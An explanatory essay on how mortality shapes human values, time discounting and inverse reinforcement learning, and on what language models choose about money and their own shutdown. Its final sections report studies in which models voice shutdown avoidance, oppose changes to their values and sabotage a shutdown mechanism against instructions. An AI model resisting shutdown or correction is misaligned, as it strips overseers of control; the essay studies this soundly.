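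A perfectly patient immortal would face what the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Suppose she owns a bottle of wine that improves by the same amount every year. Waiting would always make it better, so she would never have a reason to open it. Now suppose an equally patient woman doesn't age but has a 0.04% chance of dying each year. She should open the wine after 2,500 years, when waiting another year would improve it by only 0.04%. If she also discounted the future by 3% a year for other reasons, she should open it after about 33 years. The risk of death gives her a reason to drink the wine eventually, but impatience would make her drink it much sooner.

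Ferrero's endless life of scarce opportunities is a conjecture, and he claims only that people can coherently imagine it. Such a life might require a universe very unlike this one. It might also be miserable, since the scarce opportunities could be bad ones and every good thing might eventually run out. These are reasons to hesitate before wanting to live for ever, but they do not support Scheffler's claim that an immortal would have nothing to decide.

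Scheffler admits that some kinds of scarcity would remain if people were immortal, so the disagreement is about how much of life's urgency comes from death. That probably varies from one choice to another. A woman of 60 who is deciding whether to train as a doctor has to think about how many years she has left, but she hardly needs to when deciding whether to visit a friend who is about to emigrate.

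### A promise for ten thousand years

If two ageless people in love promised to stay together for 10,000 years, one of them would almost certainly die before the time was up. At the Swiss death rate, the chance that both would survive that long is about 1 in 3,000. A vow to stay together until one of them died would last about 1,250 years on average. As with marriage vows now, death would usually end the commitment for couples who kept their word.

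Immortals would have no such way out, and their promise could actually last 10,000 years. But such a promise is doubtful because they would change so much. A promise is useful because the person making it can commit her future self, and the person receiving it can plan around that. On Ferrero's account, an immortal may share none of her present commitments thousands of years from now. She may not even remember the promise. Both possibilities helped to defend long lives against boredom, but they also count against very long commitments.

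Ageless people would have this problem too. After 1,000 years, a couple might be bound by a vow that neither remembered making. But they could make shorter promises instead. Greene imagines a very long-lived philosophy professor with 50 years left on a contract, and a couple could similarly renew their vows every 50 years. A 50-year promise would mean as much as it does today, because either of them could break it and hurt the other.

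For people who didn't age, devoting 50 years to a partner would be a smaller sacrifice. Someone who does so today gives most of her adult life, and she can't give those years to anyone else. An ageless woman would be giving about 2% of hers. If the size of the sacrifice is part of what makes such devotion valuable, only a much longer commitment could match it. But most people want love for reasons other than the sacrifice it involves, and a devoted partner would still listen, forgive and turn down other people every day.

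### Raising a child who may die first

Most parents expect their children to outlive them. They raise children partly to manage without their parents, and many hope their children will carry something on. Among ageless people, a parent and a grown-up child would face the same risk of death each year, so each would be equally likely to die first. A parent of two would have a two-thirds chance of outliving at least one child, and a parent of three a three-quarters chance.

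In an ageless world, many parents would still lose a child, usually after centuries together. That would be terrible even after so long, but it would not make raising children pointless. Parents of a child with a fatal illness already know she will die before them, and few people think their care is wasted. They comfort her, teach her and enjoy her company because this makes her life better now.

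Immortal parents and children would never lose each other to death. Children would still be born helpless and, as Fischer points out, could suffer without dying, so their parents would still have plenty to do. However, the hope that a child will carry on after her parents depends constitutively on mortality, because it would make no sense if parents never died. If people were ageless but could still die, that hope would only be weaker, since about half of all children would still outlive a given parent.

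### If humanity died out soon after us

Scheffler (2012) separately argues in *The Afterlife* that much of what people value depends on other people living after them. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. He predicts that most people would be deeply dismayed, even though they would not be there to see it, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing.

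Some projects would be more vulnerable than others. A project is vulnerable if it may not succeed until long after the people working on it have died, or if its value lies in benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research is vulnerable for both reasons, as are many attempts to reform institutions or protect the environment. Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship, which have no such practical aim but usually need an audience.

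The asteroid is horrifying partly because it would kill people the reader loves. Scheffler therefore also considers a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where people become infertile. Everyone lives out a normal life, but no new generation follows. He thinks many activities would still come to seem pointless. If he is right, people's sense that their activities are worthwhile depends on strangers being born in a way that it does not depend on their own survival. Everyone already knows they will die, and most people still find plenty worth doing.

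Scheffler admits that these predictions about how people would react are conjectures, and that not everyone may share the attitudes he describes. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, accepts that people have reason to hope humanity survives them, but doubts that this reveals as much about their values as Scheffler thinks. Scheffler takes the dismay as a sign that people care about more than experiences. Cholbi answers that someone who cared only about experiences could be just as dismayed, out of sympathy for the last generation, who would grieve for each other and watch their projects fail. Scheffler also thinks the reaction shows that people do not simply add up good and bad consequences. Cholbi argues that if future people were going to have lives barely worth living, any reasonable person would take that into account before trying to keep humanity going.

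The claim about research still holds despite this criticism, because it depends on the purpose of research. For example, a cure can help very few people if it arrives a month before the end of the world.

Agelessness would change who those people were. At the Swiss death rate, an ageless woman who started a 200-year project would have a 92% chance of living to see it finished. If eight billion ageless people stopped having children, at that rate it would take about 57,000 years for their expected number to fall to one. Cancer researchers would still have patients for tens of thousands of years, but a woman who wanted grandchildren would lose the chance of having them as soon as births stopped.

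## Does an origin in mortality count against a value?

An origin in mortality is not by itself a reason to give up a value, but it can weaken the defence of a value people already have other reasons to doubt.

An attempt to discredit a value by explaining how it evolved is called an *evolutionary debunking argument*. Applied to mortality, it runs like this:

1. People hold a certain value because their ancestors lived under certain death rates.
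2. Those death rates would have produced the value whether or not it was correct.
3. If people would hold a value whether or not it was correct, the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is.
4. So people have no reason to trust the value unless something else supports it.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose a woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. She has lost her reason for believing it, so she should look it up. But she hasn't learned that the belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild there.

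The best-known version of the argument is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Her target is *realism*, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone feels or would feel about them. She argues that natural selection strongly shaped what people value, and that realists cannot explain how this could have led people to the truth about what is valuable.

If selection had no connection with true values, trusting it would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. Reflection could not correct people's values, because they can test them only against other values, which selection also shaped. A realist might answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognize what was truly valuable. Street thinks it is simpler to say that ancestors who cared about their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not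 that survival had any value independent of what people felt.

### What else the argument would discredit

This reasoning counts against parental love as much as against impatience. Street's examples of values that selection favoured include caring about one's own survival and feeling a greater duty to one's own children than to strangers. She suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children. Anyone who gives up impatience because of its origin has to explain why they still trust their horror at the death of a child.

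One answer is to reject only some values because of their origin. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone. But impartial concern may have an evolutionary origin too. *Human Values Are Contingent*, If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, traces general kindness to mental shortcuts that helped early humans predict one another and form alliances. It calls this a "glorious accident" and treats empathy as essential to what is valuable about people. Someone can accept that her kindness is an accident of evolution and still be glad to have it.

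Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, holds that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude does not by itself support or undermine the attitude. The explanation matters when people challenge the attitude on other grounds and its defenders reply that so many people would not share it unless it were justified. Evolution then offers another explanation of why so many people share it. On this view, an evolutionary explanation can remove one defence of impatience, but it does not weaken the case for parental love unless someone first finds a separate objection to loving one's children.

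The argument also assumes realism, the view that values can be correct or incorrect independently of people, which many philosophers deny. Street herself concludes that realism is mistaken, not that people should abandon their values. If what is valuable depends on what people would endorse after reflection, there is no independent truth that evolution could have led them away from.

Dale and Saad warn that treating values as entirely dependent on people's attitudes only partly protects them from challenges based on how they evolved. Suppose someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop that belief if she reflected on all the facts, including how it evolved. The facts about evolution would then count against her belief even on this view.

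Finally, an origin in mortality can count against a value only if the value really has that origin. Street says that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and that people in this field often make the mistake of assuming that every trait is an adaptation. Several popular claims about mortality have the same weakness. High death rates favour early births only under certain kinds of crowding, and the risk of death explains less than 1% of the impatience that experiments find over a year.

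Disproving the claim that a value came from mortality may not protect the value from criticism. If selection made people impatient because waiting meant less food or growth for their ancestors, that cause would be no more closely connected with the truth about value than death rates are. A critic could make the same argument about those losses instead of death rates.

### When the cause is also a reason

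The argument does not apply to discounting for a real chance of death, because that chance is both a cause of the preference and a reason for it. Such discounting also corrects itself, because people have less reason for it when their risk falls. Parfit says all plausible theories of self-interest allow for uncertainty in this way, and Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, calls the point uncontroversial.

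People can still get the odds wrong. Rural Malawians, for example, greatly overestimated their risk of dying. Anyone who planned on such an estimate discounted the future too much, but she needed only better information to correct this and didn't have to change her values.

A habit that a child learned from danger may have been sensible at the time. If she now lives somewhere safe, it may be a poor guide because her circumstances have changed, and it would be just as poor a guide if she had learned it from a book.

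The debunking argument is stronger against preferences fixed by selection, because they do not adjust when death rates change. A critic still has to show that such a preference now does harm or rests on a mistake.

If a value makes sense only for beings who can die, that is not a defect. Giving one's life for a friend, for example, may be admirable in anyone who can die. This value would not apply to an immortal, just as the duty to feed one's children does not apply to someone who has none, but the value would still be right for mortals.

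### Is it irrational to want good things sooner?

Critics of pure time preference, which is wanting things sooner for no further reason, can argue against it without mentioning evolution. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, looking for self-evident moral principles in *Methods of Ethics*, held that a "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reason to care more about one moment than another. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* points out that John Rawls agreed with him on this, though they disagreed about many other things. Sidgwick also separated the question of how moral judgements arise from the question of whether they are valid.

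Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who often chooses a much worse pain later over a mild pain soon. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude. Parfit thinks the best objection to this attitude is that a pain hurts no less because it comes later. But a pain also hurts no less when a stranger feels it, so anyone who makes this objection must explain why it is rational to care more about one's own pain than a stranger's.

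Parfit also describes a patient who wakes in hospital not knowing whether he had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday, which a drug made him forget, or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours yesterday. If the timing of a pain can never matter, that hope is as irrational as Proximus's choices. According to *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, most philosophers until fairly recently accepted the preference for past pain but rejected the preference for distant pain. Parfit's cases make it hard to defend that combination.

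Followers of David Hume defend pure time preference by saying that basic desires need no reasons, so a preference for having things sooner cannot be irrational just because it lacks one. Podgorski also cites Christopher Lowry and Martin Peterson, who argue that some grounds for a desire neither support it nor count against it, and that people may act on those grounds.

Another defence of discounting is that people have less reason to care about a future self who shares few of their memories and aims. Podgorski tests this with a case in which Jekyll needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that changes his personality and suppresses his memories for a day. The operation will take one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the single hour, even though he has little in common with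 the person who would suffer for two. If having less in common with a future self does justify discounting, it would still do so after ageing ended, since a woman might have very little in common with herself in 1,000 years.

Critics also argue that impatience can make people act against their own plans. In one of Podgorski's examples, someone on Monday counts Tuesday's pleasure at half its value and Wednesday's at two-thirds of Tuesday's. She would pay a small fee to exchange six units of pleasure on Tuesday for ten on Wednesday, because she values those ten as much as 6.7 units on Tuesday. On Tuesday, if she again halves the value of pleasure a day away, the ten units are worth only five to her, so she pays a second fee to get back the six she started with.

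This does not happen to people who discount at a constant rate. It also need not happen to people who become more patient as time passes, such as a farmer who trusts her grain store more the longer the grain survives.

Arif Ahmed argues that the defence based on fading connections faces the problem of reversed choices, because those connections weaken at different speeds and so would not justify a constant rate of discounting. Podgorski answers that people's preferences often change without being irrational, and he finds serious weaknesses in most arguments on both sides. The case against pure time preference is therefore reasonable but incomplete, and showing that the preference evolved would not complete it.

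### Impatience, legacy and early parenthood

Selection probably favoured both impatience and prudence. Ancestors who took no care of their futures would have died sooner, so if an origin in survival discredits impatience, it discredits prudence too. Prudence has better support in particular cases, such as when impatience leads someone to pay twice for nothing or to spend money that she will badly need at 80. But saving less because she may not live to 80 is also prudent, as long as she has the odds about right.

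*Legacy and concern for posterity.* Suppose a woman pays for a wall that will protect a town from floods in 200 years. She may want the town to be safe, or she may want to be remembered. If she learned that her wish to be remembered was only a way of coping with the fear of death, she might care less about having her name on the wall. The evidence for that explanation is weak, but even if it were true, there would still be a reason to build the wall, because people in the town would drown without it.

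The woman's concern for posterity may favour her grandchildren over strangers born centuries later. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen considers whether partiality to closer kin could justify giving later generations less weight, and defends the idea against Parfit's objections. Partiality to kin has a well-supported evolutionary explanation, but if that were enough reason to reject the partiality, parents would also have to stop favouring their own living children.

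A woman who wants children by 35 only because her fertility will decline has a good reason for that deadline. If her fertility lasted, she could wait without giving up anything she wanted from having children.

The evolutionary explanation of parental love is much better supported than the claim that high death rates favoured early births. So many hunter-gatherer children died young that parents could greatly increase how many of theirs survived by protecting them. If an origin in mortality counted against a value, people should therefore distrust their love for their children more than their wish to have them young. Almost nobody thinks they should, because children need love however long people live, while the wish to have them young is useful only as long as fertility declines with age.

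### What an AI should do with these arguments

Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments matter for AI because people have to decide which values an AI should follow, and because the AI may later change its values in response to such arguments. If the most sweeping debunking arguments were right, nobody would know which values to choose. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not help, because that instruction also rests on a value judgement.

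People may want an AI to take account of evidence about where their values came from. If so, that evidence is relevant even to an AI meant only to do what people want, even though a want does not have to be correct.

Hiding debunking arguments from a capable AI would probably fail, because the relevant facts about evolution are scattered through its training data. An AI that noticed gaps might also infer that someone had hidden a good argument. Training it to accept some debunking arguments is risky too, because an AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species on the grounds that the prejudice has tribal origins might go on to reject people's special concern for friends and family.

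Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding well would not fix one that was already dangerous. They also want people to be able to correct the AI's mistakes.

They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They suggest starting with three copies of GPT-4, one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. Researchers would show the members invented evidence that people think premature death is bad only because of how they evolved. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. If the parliament required unanimity, one vote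 against the killing would be enough to pass the test.

Passing would show little by itself, because the members might refuse to kill for money whatever they thought of the evidence. Researchers would learn more by running the same vote with and without the evidence. Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, even if they have learned to argue for different theories.

Dale and Saad acknowledge other limits. Members might collude or fall into groupthink, and a large parliament that needed unanimity might never act. The design also assumes that waiting is safer than acting, which is false in combat or on a motorway. It could also be false for decisions about ageing, because people would keep dying while a parliament failed to agree whether to support a treatment.

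## Why an AI learning from mortal people can misread what they want

An AI that learns what people want by watching them can mistake the effects of a short life for their tastes, because both can produce the same choices.

The standard method for inferring what people want from their behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides which outcomes earn a reward, and a program learns by trial and error how to earn as much as possible. In the inverse version, the program watches a person and works out which rewards would make her actions sensible. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved route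 quality by 16% to 24%. The travellers' mortality hardly mattered because a trip is usually over within hours, but mortality matters much more when an AI learns from someone's decisions about savings or a career.

### One discount rate, several explanations

Suppose a woman discounts future rewards by 1% a year. If λ is the yearly hazard she expects and ρ is her pure time preference, she gives a reward *t* years away a weight of

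e^(−λt) × e^(−ρt) = e^(−(λ + ρ)t)

The first factor is her chance of being alive to collect the reward, which depends on her hazard λ. The second is her taste for getting rewards sooner, measured by ρ. Her choices reveal only the product of the two factors, so an AI can learn that λ and ρ add up to 1% but not how large each one is. The split affects her choices only when her hazard changes, for example because a treatment cuts it to 0.05%.

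| Source of the 1% | Weight on a reward 100 years away, now | Weight after the hazard falls to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| All expected death | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Half death, half taste | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| All taste (she ignores death) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If an AI managing her savings could spend $500 now to give her $1,000 in 100 years, it should do so in the first two cases but not the third. Watching her for longer under today's conditions would not help the AI tell the cases apart, because she would make the same choices in every row. Other causes of discounting, such as waiting costs, make the problem harder by adding more terms to the sum.

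People act on the risk of death they believe they face, so an AI can misread them if it subtracts the real death rate from their discount rate. Economists call the assumption that beliefs match the true odds *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. It would have failed badly in rural Malawi, where people's beliefs implied a yearly risk of death of roughly 10%, while life tables implied about 2%. If a villager discounted by 12% a year, an AI that relied on life tables would attribute ten percentage points to a preference for earlier rewards, when her own beliefs left only two. If she then became safe and knew it, the AI would give a reward ten years away a weight of 0.37, while she would give it about 0.8.

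An AI can also mistake a person's expectation that little time is left for a dislike of novelty. Tannira and Bettencourt analyse a choice between a safe option and an untested one. Suppose a woman's usual restaurant gives her 0.6 units of pleasure per visit, while a new one has a 30% chance of giving her 1 unit every time and a 70% chance of never giving her any. One visit would show her which kind of restaurant it is. If each dinner has a 90% chance of being followed by another, she should try the new place. If illness lowers that chance to 50%, she should stay with the old one. An AI that watched her while she was ill might keep booking the old restaurant after she recovered.

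### Different wants behind the same behaviour

The woman of 30 pays into a pension every month, probably because she wants to be comfortable when she is too old to work. It is implausible that she just enjoys making the payments, but that would also explain everything she has done. Rawat and Rust show that an observer can always construct an explanation of this second kind by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. This fits her behaviour perfectly without assuming that she wants anything from the future. If she stopped ageing, however, the first explanation predicts that she would stop paying, while the second predicts that she would continue.

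An AI can also infer imaginary rewards that cancel out. Suppose a person counts next year 0.99 times as much as this year. The AI might wrongly infer that starting a course causes her 1,000 units of misery now and 1,010 units of joy a year later, whatever she does then. At 0.99, that joy is worth almost exactly 1,000 units now, so the mistake doesn't affect the AI's predictions of what she will do. If a longer life raises the figure to 0.9995, the AI will calculate a net gain of nearly 10 units from starting the course. If it had inferred a million units of misery and 1.01 million of joy, the imaginary gain would be nearly 10,000.

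An AI can be badly wrong about what a person wants even when it is almost right about how much she discounts the future. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They measure the distance between true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all plans in the same order, to 1. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred rewards about 0.5 away from the true ones, which means the two are almost unrelated. Small errors about how the world responds to a person's actions can do the same. These are worst cases, and an AI that considered only simple and plausible wants might avoid many of them, but it would then be relying on its idea of what is plausible as well as on what it had observed.

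### People who plan badly

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although experiments suggest that their discount rates fall with delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits at the step after that have a reward of 30. Someone who values rewards one step away at a half and rewards two steps away at a third values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she wants to join and exercise. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

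She could stick to her original plan, join and never exercise, or foresee the problem and not join. She could do any of these with the same wants and the same discounting, so an AI has to know how she deals with temptation before it can infer what she wants.

Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of such a person generally does not reveal her wants precisely enough to predict what she would do if she discounted the future differently. This holds in nearly every setting they consider, as long as the old and new ways of discounting give the next step different weights. An AI faces this problem when it tries to predict the choices of someone whose risk of death has fallen.

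Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not know how a person plans. Such an observer can make any set of wants fit any behaviour by assuming a method of planning to match. For example, a woman who spends everything at 30 and is poor at 70 may care little about old age and plan well, or care a great deal about it and plan badly. She might even hate everything she gets and plan so perversely that she keeps getting it.

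When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this method can't reliably identify what a person wants, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. It is also about as simple to suppose that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want as to accept the sensible explanation. Observing her in more situations may not help.

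An AI therefore needs what are called normative assumptions, such as assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. But they agree much less about pure time preference, which some philosophers consider a mistake and others a taste like any other. Two AIs that watched the same woman but made opposite assumptions about time preference could give her opposite advice about saving.

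### Evidence that could separate death from taste

The simplest extra evidence is what people say about their own survival. If the woman who discounts by 1% a year expects a yearly hazard of 0.4%, taste and other causes account for the remaining 0.6%. This works only if she reports her beliefs honestly and acts on them. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from behaviour when they already know the goal. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis that could estimate what servers believed about their chances because they could safely be assumed to want to win. Researchers can't be as sure what a person wants from the next 50 years.

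Comparing annuities with bequests could help separate how much people discount the future because they might die from how much they discount it for other reasons. An annuity pays only while its owner is alive, whereas an ordinary investment passes to her heirs. Suppose a woman will give up $100 now for at least $139 in ten years if she must be alive to receive it, or for at least $125 if her heirs would receive it after her death. If she values money for her heirs as much as money for herself, the ratio of the two sums implies that she expects about a 90% chance of surviving the ten years, and the $125 reflects only her other reasons for discounting. If she cares nothing about her heirs, she will ask for $139 in both cases, and the comparison can't separate the two. Researchers would therefore also need evidence, such as her will or her gifts, of how much she cares about her heirs.

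They could also ask her to assume that she is certain to be alive at 90, and then to divide a sum between the ages of 60 and 90. This removes her chance of survival from the question if she can set aside what she expects, which many people may find hard.

The best evidence would come from observing the same people before and after their prospects of survival changed. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant, if she plans well and her discounting is known. They also cite a result that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors. Young and old people have different horizons, but they may also want different things, so comparing them is not enough. The arrival of AIDS treatment in Malawi changed the survival prospects of the same people, but the researchers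 did not measure those people's patience.

Some predictions don't need this evidence. Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every explanation that fits the data. An AI could probably be confident that the 30-year-old woman would still like the sea if she stopped ageing, even if it could not predict how much she would save.

### Discount factors in machines

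Programmers give learning programs a discount factor too, usually written γ. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t as much as an immediate one. In 2019, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out how this relates to the risk of being cut off. If the hazard at each step is λ, then

γ = e^(−λ)

is the chance that the task continues to the next step. A hazard of 1% gives a γ of 0.99, and a hazard of 0.05% gives 0.9995. A program that will certainly continue but discounts by 1% a step behaves just like one that does not discount but has a 1% chance of being stopped each time. So an observer would have the same trouble with the program as with the woman, although its programmer could explain what the number was for.

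Fedus and colleagues also built a program for conditions in which the hazard is uncertain. It learned the value of its actions under many discount factors at once, then combined those values to discount future rewards along a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. Learning over several horizons often improved a strong game-playing program, even when the program did not use the curve to choose its actions.

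Tannira and Bettencourt note that programmers mostly choose the discount factor, γ, for computational convenience. The choice could still affect the people an AI serves. If each step were a day and γ were 0.99, a reward a year away would count for only 2.5% of its value. An assistant trained this way would neglect its user's retirement, however patient she was.

### What language models choose when offered money

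Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting text. Nearly everything people have written about saving, careers and children assumes that the reader will age and die. A model could therefore learn to give advice suited to short lives, even if no one chose how much weight its advice should give the future.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that a model valued as much as the immediate $1,000. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's answers often do, and larger models generally fitted one better than smaller models. The paper concludes that such models give considerable weight to the future. The shape alone doesn't show this, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep or shallow. The main analysis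 also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found similar inconsistency in most of the models tested, including several designed to reason at length. In tests with delayed rewards of about $25 to $85, these models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the delay shortened or the reward for waiting grew.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested were more patient than people. The models answered a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The human comparison group's answers imply that money 90 days away was worth about 46% as much to them as money now. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower, which puts the same figure at 72% to 87%. But asking for step-by-step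 reasoning made one small Qwen model less patient and a slightly larger one more patient.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a choice with a right answer. The models could take $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, but a deadline of one to five years meant that only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small Qwen model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Without a deadline, the order had not changed its preference. Stable answers to one question are therefore poor evidence that a model will choose sensibly when the time available changes. Frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time, although the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

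When a language model seems patient, it may only be describing how patient people are. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller, earlier sums. Asked how it knew its answer, the model replied that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate common among people. Models can be wrong about how they produced an answer, so this explanation proves little, but it is plausible because a language model has no bodily needs to meet while it waits.

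There is also evidence that something inside the models affects these choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the small Qwen model's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that a pattern learned from short- and long-term answers can also change a model's advice to a user about taking money now or later. The models are therefore doing more than repeating particular sentences, but an internal setting that makes them favour later rewards could have come entirely from human writing.

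Models' answers also reflect assumptions about their users. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether users from 193 countries should accept a given payment for a one-hour delay to an appointment. The average acceptable payment was $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. A country's average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries for two models, while its patience score explained less than 30% for every model. When the question was rephrased in one way, Mistral Large 3's acceptable payment was $25 in every country.

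Income is a reasonable guide to the wages a person loses by waiting, but a poor guide to how much she minds waiting. An assistant that confused the two would postpone a poor woman's appointment for less money than a rich woman's, even if both hated waiting equally. It could make a similar mistake about lifespan by assuming that a 60-year-old user had little time left when she had stopped ageing.

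### How models respond to their own ending

Human writing also often expresses fear of death, so models might learn to write about their own shutdown as people write about dying. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires from 2023 in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. In the paper's own tests, a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios. According to the paper, choosing "keep" does not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself.

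*Utility Engineering* studied a related attitude, opposition to having one's values changed. The researchers identified which of two outcomes a model preferred, then asked how it valued a future in which it had the opposite preference. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. The paper says this does not show that the models actively resist such changes. People can object to a change in their values without fearing death.

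A model's actions are better evidence than its answers, but they are still hard to interpret. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes experiments by the research group Palisade in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told not to interfere. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that researchers have explained such behaviour without supposing that models are self-aware. A model that has been shut down cannot finish its task, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. A person might likewise stay in a burning laboratory to save her results, even though she still fears death.

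*Existential Indifference* suggests studying how models write about ending before anything is at stake. It predicts that a model at ease with its own ending would not resist shutdown. But such a model could still resist if unfinished tasks cause the resistance. A better test would compare how a model responds to shutdown before and after it finishes a task, with everything else kept the same. If the model resisted only before finishing, its resistance would be hard to attribute to a fear of ending.

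In another benchmark described in the paper, a model decides whether new software should replace old software, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the candidate. The model shows bias if it invents drawbacks to switching when it is the old system but dismisses the same drawbacks when it is the candidate. General caution about upgrades can't explain the difference, because only the role changes. However, the model might just be playing the part of a threatened system.

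Training can make a model talk as if it values its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on written answers that treated their continued operation as worth preserving. One answer to "Are you alive?" said that the model was not biologically alive, but that shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The study then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, each lasting up to eight turns. A separate AI judge scored how strongly the models tried to preserve themselves, from 1 to 10. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued for its survival but did not refuse or deceive. The attitude had spread beyond the training examples, so even if a model expresses an attitude consistently in new situations, it might not hold that attitude without such training.

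Developers can also train models to think about their own endings differently from how people think about death. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to explore what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its case must mirror a human's. Anthropic also recognizes that how an idea such as death applies to Claude depends on what counts as Claude's self. A person has one body and one continuous life, but a company can run many copies of a model at once, and a conversation can end while the model remains in storage. The end of a conversation, the deletion of a copy and the retirement of a model are different events, and none of them is much like a human death.

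If Claude writes calmly about its own ending, it may be following this guidance, just as another model that sounds alarmed about its ending may be drawing on human stories about dying.

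## Extrapolating human values to much longer lives

An AI that cannot infer people's wants from their choices could try to work out what they would want under better conditions. It would then have to decide how long the people it imagines will live. In the best-known plan of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by asking what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

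Yudkowsky proposes an AI that would act on wishes that many people would strongly share if they knew more and were more the people they wish they were. It would leave options open where it could not predict what people would decide. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would ask for box B. Fred also plans to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, but he is really acting out of hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he were more the person he wishes he were, the plan would horrify him, so an AI would not help him by carrying it out.

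### Does growing up further mean living for centuries?

Yudkowsky uses the phrase about growing up together to mean contact with other people, so it does not by itself allow an AI to imagine people who live for centuries. He does not want the AI to work out what Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell, because social life helps to make people kinder. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky describes the ideal calculation as giving someone new knowledge, having her think for a year, and seeing what she believes after fifty years of growing up. Fifty years would take the woman from 30 to 80, an ordinary lifespan. He sets no upper limit on the number of years, but he wants the AI to extrapolate people's wishes only in ways they would want. So it could consult an imaginary version of her aged 1,000 if she would want it to.

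Living for 1,000 years would give a woman ten centuries of memories and perhaps a different character, but learning that she will live another 1,000 years can leave her exactly as she was the day before. If she will in fact die at 85, then knowing more includes knowing that she will die at that age.

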